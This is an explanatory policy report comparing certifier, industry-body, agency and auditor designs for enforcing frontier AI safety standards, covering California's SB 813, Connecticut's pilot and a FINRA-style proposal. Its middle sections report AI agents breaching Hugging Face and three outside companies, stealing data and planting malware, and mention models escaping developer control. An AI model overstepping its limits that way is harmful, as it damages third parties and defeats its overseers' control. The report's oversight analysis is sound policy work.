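# Referee-style versus regulator-style institutions for enforcing AI safety standards

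## What a referee does and what a regulator does

A handful of companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments are now working out who should check that these companies meet safety standards. Most of the argument is about two kinds of institution, referees and regulators. A referee is a neutral body that judges whether a developer complies with published standards written by others. A football referee, for example, applies the laws of the game but cannot change them. A regulator is a public agency that writes binding rules, investigates developers and punishes those that break the rules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, sets the requirements for testing a drug and also decides whether the drug can go on sale.

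Most proposals for AI fall between these two models, and the names their supporters give them are a poor guide to what the institutions would do.

### Seven jobs

Oversight is easier to compare once it is split into the jobs that somebody has to do:

1. Writing the standard that the developer has to meet.
2. Choosing the checker.
3. Paying the checker.
4. Examining the developer, by testing its models, reading its documents and talking to its staff.
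5. Deciding whether the developer passed.
6. Punishing a failure.
7. Overseeing the checker, which can mean licensing it, inspecting it or overruling it.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy proposed a similar but coarser split in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, in July 2026. They would separate safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation from the outset, both structurally and financially. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while industry money would fund shared testing tools for every evaluator to use. On this view, company money does more harm in some jobs than in others, so the source of funding should be decided separately for each.

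A referee in the strict sense only examines the developer and decides whether it passed. A legislature, a standards institute or an agency writes the standard, and a court or an agency punishes failure. Because a referee has to be neutral, the developer should neither pick it nor control its pay. A regulator writes the standard, examines the developer, decides whether it passed and punishes failure. The law names the regulator, so nobody has to choose one for each case. Taxes or industry fees fund it, and the legislature, the courts and (in the United States) the president oversee it.

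The two models differ in who writes the standard, but the distinction blurs easily. If a law demands only "reasonable safeguards", whoever decides what is reasonable is in practice writing the standard. A referee can remain a referee only where the published standard is precise enough to apply. AI may not have such standards yet. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

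### Two meanings of "referee"

People in the AI debate rarely use "referee" this strictly. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American securities brokers with industry money and under government supervision. Constantin (2026) called it a referee the same day, in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. According to Fortune (2026), the body would test models and develop its own assessment protocols, including the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier". It could also coordinate a slowdown of the whole industry. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that FINRA, too, both writes and enforces rules for its industry. An organization that writes the tests, decides who has to take them and grades the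 results is closer to a regulator with private staff than to a referee.

About two weeks later, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, used the word differently in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). He applied it to independent verification organizations (IVOs), government-licensed private bodies that compete to certify developers. The government sets the required outcomes, which fits the strict sense of the word. But the developer would typically select and pay the certifier, and Weil objects that this gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Supporters also expect certifiers to set better technical standards than an agency could and to keep them current, so a certifier would write some of the standards it applies.

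Neither use describes a body that only examines and decides, but that strict idea has some support. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, called for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator under White House control. If one body set the standards, another did the auditing, and the auditor's findings were final, the auditor would be a referee in the strict sense.

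### Standards, certificates, audits, licences and liability

A safety standard is a stated requirement that a developer or a model must meet. A process standard governs what the developer does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, consists mostly of process standards. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of frontier AI safety law. An outcome standard governs what the system must not do, however careful its developer was. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included one in a draft federal bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarized in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in losses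 or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Anyone can confirm that a company has published a safety framework, but a company can do that and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic's outcome test is much closer to what the public cares about. To apply it, though, a checker has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened, which leaves a great deal to the checker's judgement.

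Certification is a formal finding that a developer or model meets a standard, with legal or commercial consequences. Weil describes a pilot scheme, enacted by Connecticut in spring 2026, under which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it from lawsuits. An audit is an outside examination that ends in a report, but the auditor need not reach a finding and can list weaknesses in a developer's security while leaving others to decide whether the developer has failed. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

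A licence is government permission to do something that is otherwise illegal. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) contrasted licensing with ordinary enforcement by a supervisory authority, which penalizes breaches after they happen. They distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, and saw a reason to consider the second because a model can be stolen or leaked before release. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a licensing scheme for the United States, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to vote to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller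 ones. The scheme is a framework and not yet a bill. Current federal policy, by contrast, is set out in President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which offers developers a voluntary government review and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk noted in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Certification becomes licensing once the law forbids release without a certificate. Hassabis's plan includes that step, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had been shown to work, models would have to pass it to reach the US market.

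Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Courts enforce it after the damage, and it needs no checker, although lawmakers can tie it to one. The 2025 version of California's SB 813, for example, would have made it harder to win a lawsuit against a developer if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified its model. Weil would keep the liability and make developers insure against it, so that an insurer who misjudged the risk would lose its own money.

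### Four designs on the seven jobs

The table below compares four designs. The private certifier column follows the licensing schemes Weil describes, and the industry body column follows Thomas, who sets out in some detail who would do what. The auditor column combines Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require the largest developers to retain licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. The agency column is a composite because bills in Congress assign the work to different departments.

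| Job | Licensed private certifier | Supervised industry body | Government agency | Outside auditor reporting to an agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Government sets outcomes; certifier sets technical detail | Industry body, with the supervising agency's approval | Agency, within a statute | Congress, in the statute; developer, in its own safety plan |
| Choosing the checker | Developer, from a licensed list | Congress, by making membership compulsory | Congress, by naming the agency | Usually the developer, from a licensed list |
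| Paying the checker | Developer | Industry, through a compulsory levy | Taxpayers, or industry through fees | Usually the developer |
| Examining the developer | Certifier | Industry body's enforcement staff | Agency staff | Auditor |
| Deciding whether it passed | Certifier | Industry body, with appeal to the agency and then the courts | Agency, with appeal to the courts | Agency or court, using the auditor's report |
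| Punishing failure | Mainly the courts, in lawsuits where the developer has no certificate to rely on | Industry body for lesser breaches; agency for major ones | Agency, by fines or by blocking a model | Agency or court |
| Overseeing the checker | Licensing agency, which can revoke the licence | Supervising agency | Legislature, courts and president | Agency that licenses or registers auditors |

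No column describes a strict referee. The private certifier, the industry body and the agency each write some of the rules they apply. The outside auditor comes closest, since Congress writes the duties and the auditor only examines compliance. But the auditor makes no binding decision, and the developer usually hires the auditor. The auditor would fit the definition if the agency assigned it, a common fund paid it and its findings were binding.

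Proposals in the same cell of the table can differ substantially. Hassabis would have the leading AI companies fund the industry body. Thomas would put the levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no one developer had much financial leverage. The work in the agency column can also be divided between two agencies. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the Commerce Department write the regulations and the National Security Agency examine each model within 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reported.

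Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Only the department could then act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The evaluator could not halt the model directly, and might be paid by the company that developed it, as Truthout reported in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

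The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would audit risk management and report to the government, so they count as outside auditors under the seven jobs. Weil instead groups the Act with the certification schemes because it uses licensed IVOs.

### Why the choice became urgent in 2026

The federal government was already stopping AI models before it had a settled way of judging them. In early summer 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, by Thomas's account. Hassabis published his plan about a month after the Fable 5 shutdown, and within a week the administration was considering a watchdog of the same type, Claims Journal reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Then OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous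 agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. On 16 September, a coalition letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), cited a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and called for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

Competing federal proposals followed quickly. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it because, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others.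 The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day, 23 July, and by late August one Democrat was trying to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In September OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory rules with independent assessment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relied largely on internal and external auditors. In November three House members outlined the SAFE AI Act, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,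 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Democrats had by then won both chambers of the next Congress. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on the core of a bill and no agreement on whether federal law should displace state rules.

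## The case for licensed private certifiers

While Congress argued over federal bills, Connecticut and California passed laws that rely on private certifiers. Both laws draw on the idea of a competitive market in licensed oversight, which Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They described it in more detail in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and a law journal published their updated version in 2026.

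Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary version that protects participating developers from some lawsuits. Dean Ball was then a fellow at several policy institutes, including Fathom, a nonprofit that Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs. Fathom turned Ball's plan into model legislation and sponsored the California bill. These advocates work closely together, and Clark's employer is one of the companies that certifiers would check, so their endorsements should not count as independent.

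### Why create a market for oversight

Hadfield and Clark see two weaknesses in how governments have approached AI. One is a "technical deficit". Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a general aim, such as making a system robust or unbiased, into tests that an engineer could run. Governments usually hope that private standards bodies will do this. But the AI management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) mostly tells a company to adopt its own policy and objectives, assess impacts against them and keep records, so the company still decides what counts as fair or safe.

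The other weakness is a "democratic deficit". Engineers from the companies that will use the standards dominate the committees that write them, and the public often has to pay to read the results. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen ISO standards for AI and had to agree not to share them. They are content to let engineers alone decide how to keep a steam boiler from exploding, because everyone agrees on that goal. But how much risk or unfairness to accept in return for a useful technology is a political question, and they want officials who answer to voters to settle it.

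Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, government sets the goals and private firms choose the methods. The market is meant to attract money and talent. Investors spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for overseeing it. If every developer had to buy oversight, investors would have a reason to fund better tests, and safety engineers at AI companies would have a reason to leave and sell them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that a government could produce such tools even if it could hire the engineers, because they think public bodies are poorly suited to taking financial risks on new technology. They give little support for this claim. Britain set up a government institute in 2023 to evaluate AI systems, which is the kind of work they expect the market to do better.

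The hacking incidents of summer 2026 gave advocates a simpler argument. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody had noticed at the time. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knew of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. They think much of the expertise for outside checks already exists, in nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research and in security and audit firms, but that there is no system that requires and pays for the work. They also expect insurers to start covering AI risks once they can rely on assessments by someone other than the developer.

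The incidents show that self-reporting is fragile, but a certifier might not have caught them. It would have needed access to the records of Anthropic's internal tests, and a yearly audit might still have found the break-ins months late.

Freedman also argues that if the government defined the standard and independent experts reported whether a model met it, the split would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that politics involves. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, quotes those words in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* and calls the hope fanciful. He notes that the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. Scholl is right that no institution can stop politicians from disputing a finding. Freedman's split could still make it harder for an official to change the finding itself, but a government that licenses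 the certifiers could use their licences to pressure them.

### How a developer would get a certificate, and lose it

The government starts by choosing an outcome. For self-driving cars, Hadfield and Clark suggest that it could set a maximum accident rate. For frontier AI, their example is the danger that somebody uses a model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A government panel of experts would license companies whose work justified high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks could not get a model to help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The panel would decide what "high confidence" meant, revise its view as it watched the companies work, and perhaps replace the phrase with specific measurements later.

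This example also shows how hard it is to separate facts from political choices. "High confidence" combines a finding about the model with a decision about how much risk to tolerate. The panel makes that decision when it grants a licence, but the red-teaming company has to make it again for each model it tests.

Ball leaves more to the private bodies. In his outline, a government commission licenses organizations that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. Each organization then publishes its own safety and security standards, without the government first setting an outcome. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026), Fathom agrees with Hadfield and Clark on this point. It wants the government to define "safe enough" and decide how to measure it.

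Next the developer chooses a certifier. Hadfield and Clark would require this, but a developer could pick any licensed firm and switch to another. Ball would let developers stay out. Fathom describes its basic model as opt-in, but it now wants participation to be mandatory where a catastrophe is possible. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and self-improving AI systems. It would keep participation voluntary for ordinary injury and property damage.

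The certifier then examines the developer. Ball proposes a yearly audit of the whole company, including its internal research and business practices. He prefers this to certifying individual models because developers update them almost weekly, and any legal definition of a "frontier" model soon goes out of date. Hadfield and Clark imagine something closer to continuous monitoring. For example, a private regulator of self-driving cars could collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour. Fathom insists that certifiers test the models with their own tools, not just confirm that a company follows its own plan.

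In Ball's scheme, a developer that passes gets a safe harbour, which protects it from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The private body can withdraw this protection if the developer stops complying with the standards, and the protection does not apply where the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government periodically reviews and relicenses each private body, and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for instance by ignoring a developer's breaches. Hadfield and Clark would likewise let the government suspend a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

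The proposals differ most on punishment. Hadfield and Clark call their private firms regulators in the literal sense, because the firms could impose requirements and collect fines. Their power would come from the contract with the developer and from government authorization. Ball's private bodies can revoke the safe harbour, but his outline gives them no power to fine. Scholl criticizes the Fathom version for having no meaningful penalty short of ending the relationship. A certifier that found a moderate breach would have to overlook it or drop a paying client.

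Freedman's reasoning may explain the omission. If certifiers are there to establish facts, the power to fine would involve them in the coercive choices he wants to leave to government. Fathom does want some way to stop a dangerous release, such as letting a public official seek a court order. This division of labour is coherent, but it depends on an official being willing to act. A private regulator with the power to fine would depend less on officials but would be much further from a neutral referee.

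### The liability bargain

Ball's plan is voluntary, so it works only if developers want the safe harbour enough to accept an audit. He also thinks that limiting lawsuits over misuse is good policy in its own right. He argues that advanced AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, with an unlimited range of uses. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. On his view, if AI developers were liable for every misuse of their models, they would have to pay for much of the harm that people do with intelligence.

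Ball also distrusts courts as a source of safety rules, because the first real standards for AI would come from judges and juries with no special knowledge of it, in whatever cases happened to reach trial. Plaintiffs would tend to sue the company with the most money rather than the one most at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup that ran partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its part. He also considers lawsuits a wasteful way to compensate people, citing estimates that victims receive about half of what defendants pay, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

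The telephone comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Ball draws from it. He acknowledges that many of the industries protected from lawsuits in this way are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Those industries have to obey their regulators, whereas under Ball's plan a developer that disliked the standards could decline the certificate and accept the risk of being sued.

The safe harbour also covers only misuse by other people, not a developer's own accidents. Ball accepts that a developer probably should be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. His certificate would therefore have given OpenAI little or no protection over the Hugging Face breach, which involved no customer. A company worried mainly about such accidents would have much less reason to join.

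### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Scholl's main objection is that the market would not reward certifiers for testing beyond the government's minimum standard. A certifier has to meet that standard to keep its licence, but it wins customers by being quick and cheap, so further testing would cost money and bring in no business. The buyers of AI systems might not correct this. People buying a building usually want a strict fire inspection because they would suffer in a fire, but people buying an AI system might prefer a certifier that asks for few restrictions, since most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on others.

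Assigning certifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl argues that it would also destroy the incentive the scheme depends on, because certifiers that cannot compete for customers have little reason to invent better tests.

Advocates reply that a careless certifier would lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's design, certifiers compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because each must deliver the government's outcomes to stay in business. Rivals would also have a motive to expose a certifier that cheated to win clients. Hadfield and Clark admit that this works only if the threat to revoke a licence is real, which takes money, technical staff and political will. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning of what happens when government does not oversee private certifiers.

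This reply is convincing for frequent harms but weak for rare ones. If self-driving cars approved by one certifier crash twice as often as those approved by another, the government can see the difference and act on it. AI catastrophes have so far been too rare for that kind of comparison. A strict certifier and a lax one could have identical records for years, until the lax one approved a model that caused a catastrophe. To tell them apart sooner, the licensing agency would have to repeat some of their tests, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

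The small number of frontier developers is another problem. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of private regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and a real risk of losing them. They also suggest that a government could more easily watch five or ten private regulators than a thousand AI companies. That may be true for AI in banking or hiring, but there could be as many certifiers as developers at the frontier. Revoking a licence would also be harder in such a small market. Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they feared that too few would remain.

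Fathom has moved some way towards the critics. It says a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the mandatory one, and it treats whether to have one certifier or many as an open question. A single certifier would end shopping for leniency, but it would also end the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better tests. On this evidence, the market model looks best suited to common, measurable harms and is much harder to defend for the catastrophic risks that dominate the debate about frontier AI.

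### What California and Connecticut enacted

California's SB 813 followed the theory fairly closely when it began in 2025, but the final version was much more modest. The table compares three stages of the bill, using the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

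| | 2025 bill | Mid-2026 version | Law signed on 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | Attorney General, for renewable three-year terms | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a new commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| Who writes the standards | Each private body, in a plan that meets the Attorney General's minimum requirements | The commission, in a minimum tier and an advanced tier | No new standard-writer; the agency and its working groups identify existing standards |
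| What the private body does | Certifies AI models and applications, and can withdraw the certificate | Assesses systems against the advanced tier | Assesses risks, using methods that it proposes in its application |
| What the developer gains in court | A presumption that it took reasonable care | An audit that counts as evidence but does not settle the case | The same as in the mid-2026 version |

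Even the 2025 bill offered less than Ball's safe harbour. A certificate would have led the court to presume that the developer had been careful, but an injured person could still have won by proving otherwise. By June 2026 the bill had dropped the presumption and assigned the writing of standards to a seven-member commission. Technology trade groups opposed that version too. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. This objection resembles Hadfield and Clark's own complaint about rules that governments write.

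Weil wrote in July that SB 813 had failed. Its liability shield had failed by then, but the bill was still under consideration. The legislature removed the commission and passed the rest. The Senate had approved an earlier version 31 to 7, and it accepted the final version 37 to 0 on 30 August.

Under the enacted law, an IVO is an auditor that the state has recognized as expert in assessing AI risks. To qualify, it must describe its staff's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. It must be free of the developer's control. It may charge the developer market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer can still hire a different auditor next time. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons such as conflicts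 of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

The law gives IVOs no power to fine a developer, block a model or issue a certificate with a set legal effect. It expressly does not require any developer to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer cannot become liable solely because it failed to meet one of the standards.

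California's system will also take time to appear. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the approval criteria and the procedures for removing an IVO, so the state may have no approved IVOs before then.

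Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. As of July 2026, California had considered several bills that would have required companies to undergo AI audits but had enacted none. The Assembly committee concluded that the main problem was the lack of rules about who could do the audits and by what standards, which the registry is meant to address. Business groups had made the same point when they opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, calling the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent".

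The two laws deal mostly with the first half of that problem. California will be able to say which auditors are qualified before it has said how safe a model must be, the reverse of the order Hadfield and Clark proposed. Qualified auditors may still be useful if lawmakers later require audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects the laws to be a first step towards a system with more mandatory audits. OpenAI welcomed the laws as a step in the right direction.

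Connecticut, which acted in May, kept more of the original design. Its voluntary pilot runs for several years. According to Fathom, the state sets the safety outcomes and independent experts verify whether products meet them. A company that passes can advertise that it did and use its certificate in court. The limit of five IVOs keeps the state's supervisory job small but restricts the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The companies that most need checking can also decline to take part.

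Freedman hopes that other states will copy the model and produce a policy "that can be national, even if it’s not federal" (quoted in *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*, an article on McNerney's website). Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and Ohio has a bill on them. TechNet, a technology trade group, predicts instead that each state will define best practice differently and companies will face conflicting demands. To avoid such conflicts, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license the same private regulators, so that a company could satisfy several governments through one firm. California and Connecticut could try this by recognizing some of the same IVOs, but a developer would still get different legal benefits in each state.

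## The case for an industry body under government supervision

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) eliminates competition between checkers. One private body writes and enforces the rules, every company in the industry must join, and a government agency can overrule the body. Thomas (2026) proposed an SRO for AI in April in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, and his July design filled in many of the details.

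Thomas's argument starts from competition between developers. A company that spends longer on testing releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. He blames this pressure for Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee for new releases and for OpenAI's cuts to testing time. Companies might accept strict rules if their rivals had to obey them too, but antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on such rules privately. Congress could remove that risk by setting up a self-regulatory organization (SRO).

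### How FINRA works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has overseen American finance through SROs since 1934. Stock exchanges are SROs, and a company can choose which exchange to list on. Brokers, however, must join FINRA before they can trade securities, so they cannot choose a lenient overseer as developers could under most certifier schemes. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

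FINRA's rules cover matters such as customer protection, record-keeping, fraud and money laundering. After FINRA's board approves a proposed rule, FINRA files it with the SEC. Major changes need the SEC's approval after public comment. Minor ones take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, according to FINRA. Public governors cannot have significant business ties to a member firm. Despite its public majority, the board re-elected an industry executive as chair in June, the chief operating officer of the member firm Raymond James Financial (FINRA, 2026). The board also decides how to allocate the money from fines, and did so most recently in March (FINRA, 2026). Some critics see a conflict of interest in that power, and Thomas thinks Congress could avoid the problem when it writes the law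 for an AI body.

FINRA's staff monitor and examine member firms and investigate suspected breaches. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Many cases never get that far. On 5 November 2026 FINRA fined a brokerage $4.2 million for failures that included approving more than 120,000 accounts without properly verifying the customers' identities. More than 50 of those customers had sent a photograph of a landscape instead of an identity document. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it agreed to pay, repair its procedures and hire an independent consultant, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026). Some of the failures dated from January 2020, almost seven years before the fine. Enforcement that slow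 may be tolerable when the harm is many small frauds, but it would be useless against a model that could help someone build a weapon. An AI body would have to do much more of its work before a product reached customers.

### Thomas's design for AI

Any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs, would have to join. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Because it measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, Thomas wants to replace it eventually with a test of capabilities. He would give that job to the supervising agency, because membership determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and existing members would be tempted to draw the boundary to suit themselves. The agency could also designate as a member any company that had arranged its affairs to stay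 just outside the boundary.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. In April Thomas proposed a seat for every member company, but by July he preferred that members elect a smaller number of industry governors, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that favoured it. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A nominating committee with an independent majority would put candidates forward. An independent candidate would need the support of a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. Thomas thinks this would select governors whom the industry respects. It would also let the industry governors block anyone they expected to be too strict.

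The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, partly because of constitutional limits on private rulemaking. Thomas would give it further powers because he expects the industry body to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He combines the powers of two existing supervisors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the self-regulatory organization (SRO) for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular problem, but it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can add to, delete from or cancel an SRO's rules. Thomas's agency could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry body failed to respond adequately. To stop the agency from taking over the drafting, he would confine its edits to the subjects in the statute, require it to give reasons and let the courts settle disputes.

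The industry body's enforcement staff would check developers' practices, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and would work separately from the people designing the tests. Models would have to pass a set of safety evaluations before deployment, even if the company meant to use them only internally. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run further tests and, if the results were poor, fix the model or keep it off the market.

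In April Thomas would have let the industry body suspend a model whose developer skipped those steps. By July he expected the agency to handle suspensions and large fines, leaving the industry body with lighter measures such as extra testing. He thinks members would press for enforcement because each would want its rivals scrutinized. That is plausible, but half a dozen companies that meet regularly could also learn to go easy on one another. Thomas answers that the agency could punish the industry body for neglecting its duty and act against a developer directly.

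The levy on computing providers is another change from April, when Thomas proposed that AI companies pay fees themselves. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy as a share of spending on computing, to prevent the industry from underfunding the body and to limit the body's growth. Foreign developers would contribute whenever their models ran on American machines. The levy does not fully separate payers from members, because Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

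Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote. Their staff could not obtain the security clearances that some tests require, and Thomas doubts that Congress would let a Chinese company help write American rules. The law would forbid American cloud companies and resellers from offering access to models that a foreign company keeps on its own servers until the industry body had certified the version sold in the United States.

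Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, need a different rule because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. The supervising agency would test these models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared. Businesses could deploy only registered models and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas accepts that determined individuals would evade these controls. He expects the controls to work mainly on businesses, which account for most use and, in his view, much of the risk.

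### Would an agency with the same powers do as well?

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency every advantage he claims for an SRO. It could exempt the agency from civil-service pay scales and slow rulemaking procedures, fund it from the industry and put industry experts on its committees. But he argues that Congress does not do this. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. When it wants a fast regulator with industry expertise, it sets up an SRO, as it has for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

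This is a plausible prediction about Congress. But an SRO for AI would also need an ambitious statute to create the supervising agency, compel companies to join, make the rules binding and grant an antitrust exemption. A Congress willing to pass all that might also be willing to pay regulators more. The argument about competition between developers does not favour an SRO either, since an agency's rules would bind every company equally.

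The supervising agency would also need many of the experts whom Thomas says the government cannot hire, because it would have to judge the industry body's rules, write better ones when the body stalled, and test open-weight models. Thomas also wants it to evaluate frontier models before release. In April he criticized regulatory markets for making the government repeat the private auditors' tests. His own design would reduce that duplication but not eliminate it.

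He would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models. But CAISI is a fragile base for an agency because its director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

Thomas also argues that an SRO would be more independent than a federal agency. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but he could not dismiss the governors of a private nonprofit. They would still depend on an agency he controlled, which could veto board candidates, reject rules and refuse to approve the budget. The agency would also hear appeals, so an administration could excuse a favoured developer, which would then have no reason to go to court. The board would protect its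 staff from being fired for an unwelcome finding, but it could not ensure that the finding had any effect.

The comparison with FINRA has limits too. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, whereas an AI body might have a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas admits this concentrates power but adds that a dozen companies are easier to watch. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret. An AI body's examinations would produce them regularly, and its early access to every company's models would make it a prime target for spies.

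### The Hassabis, Google and Treasury proposals

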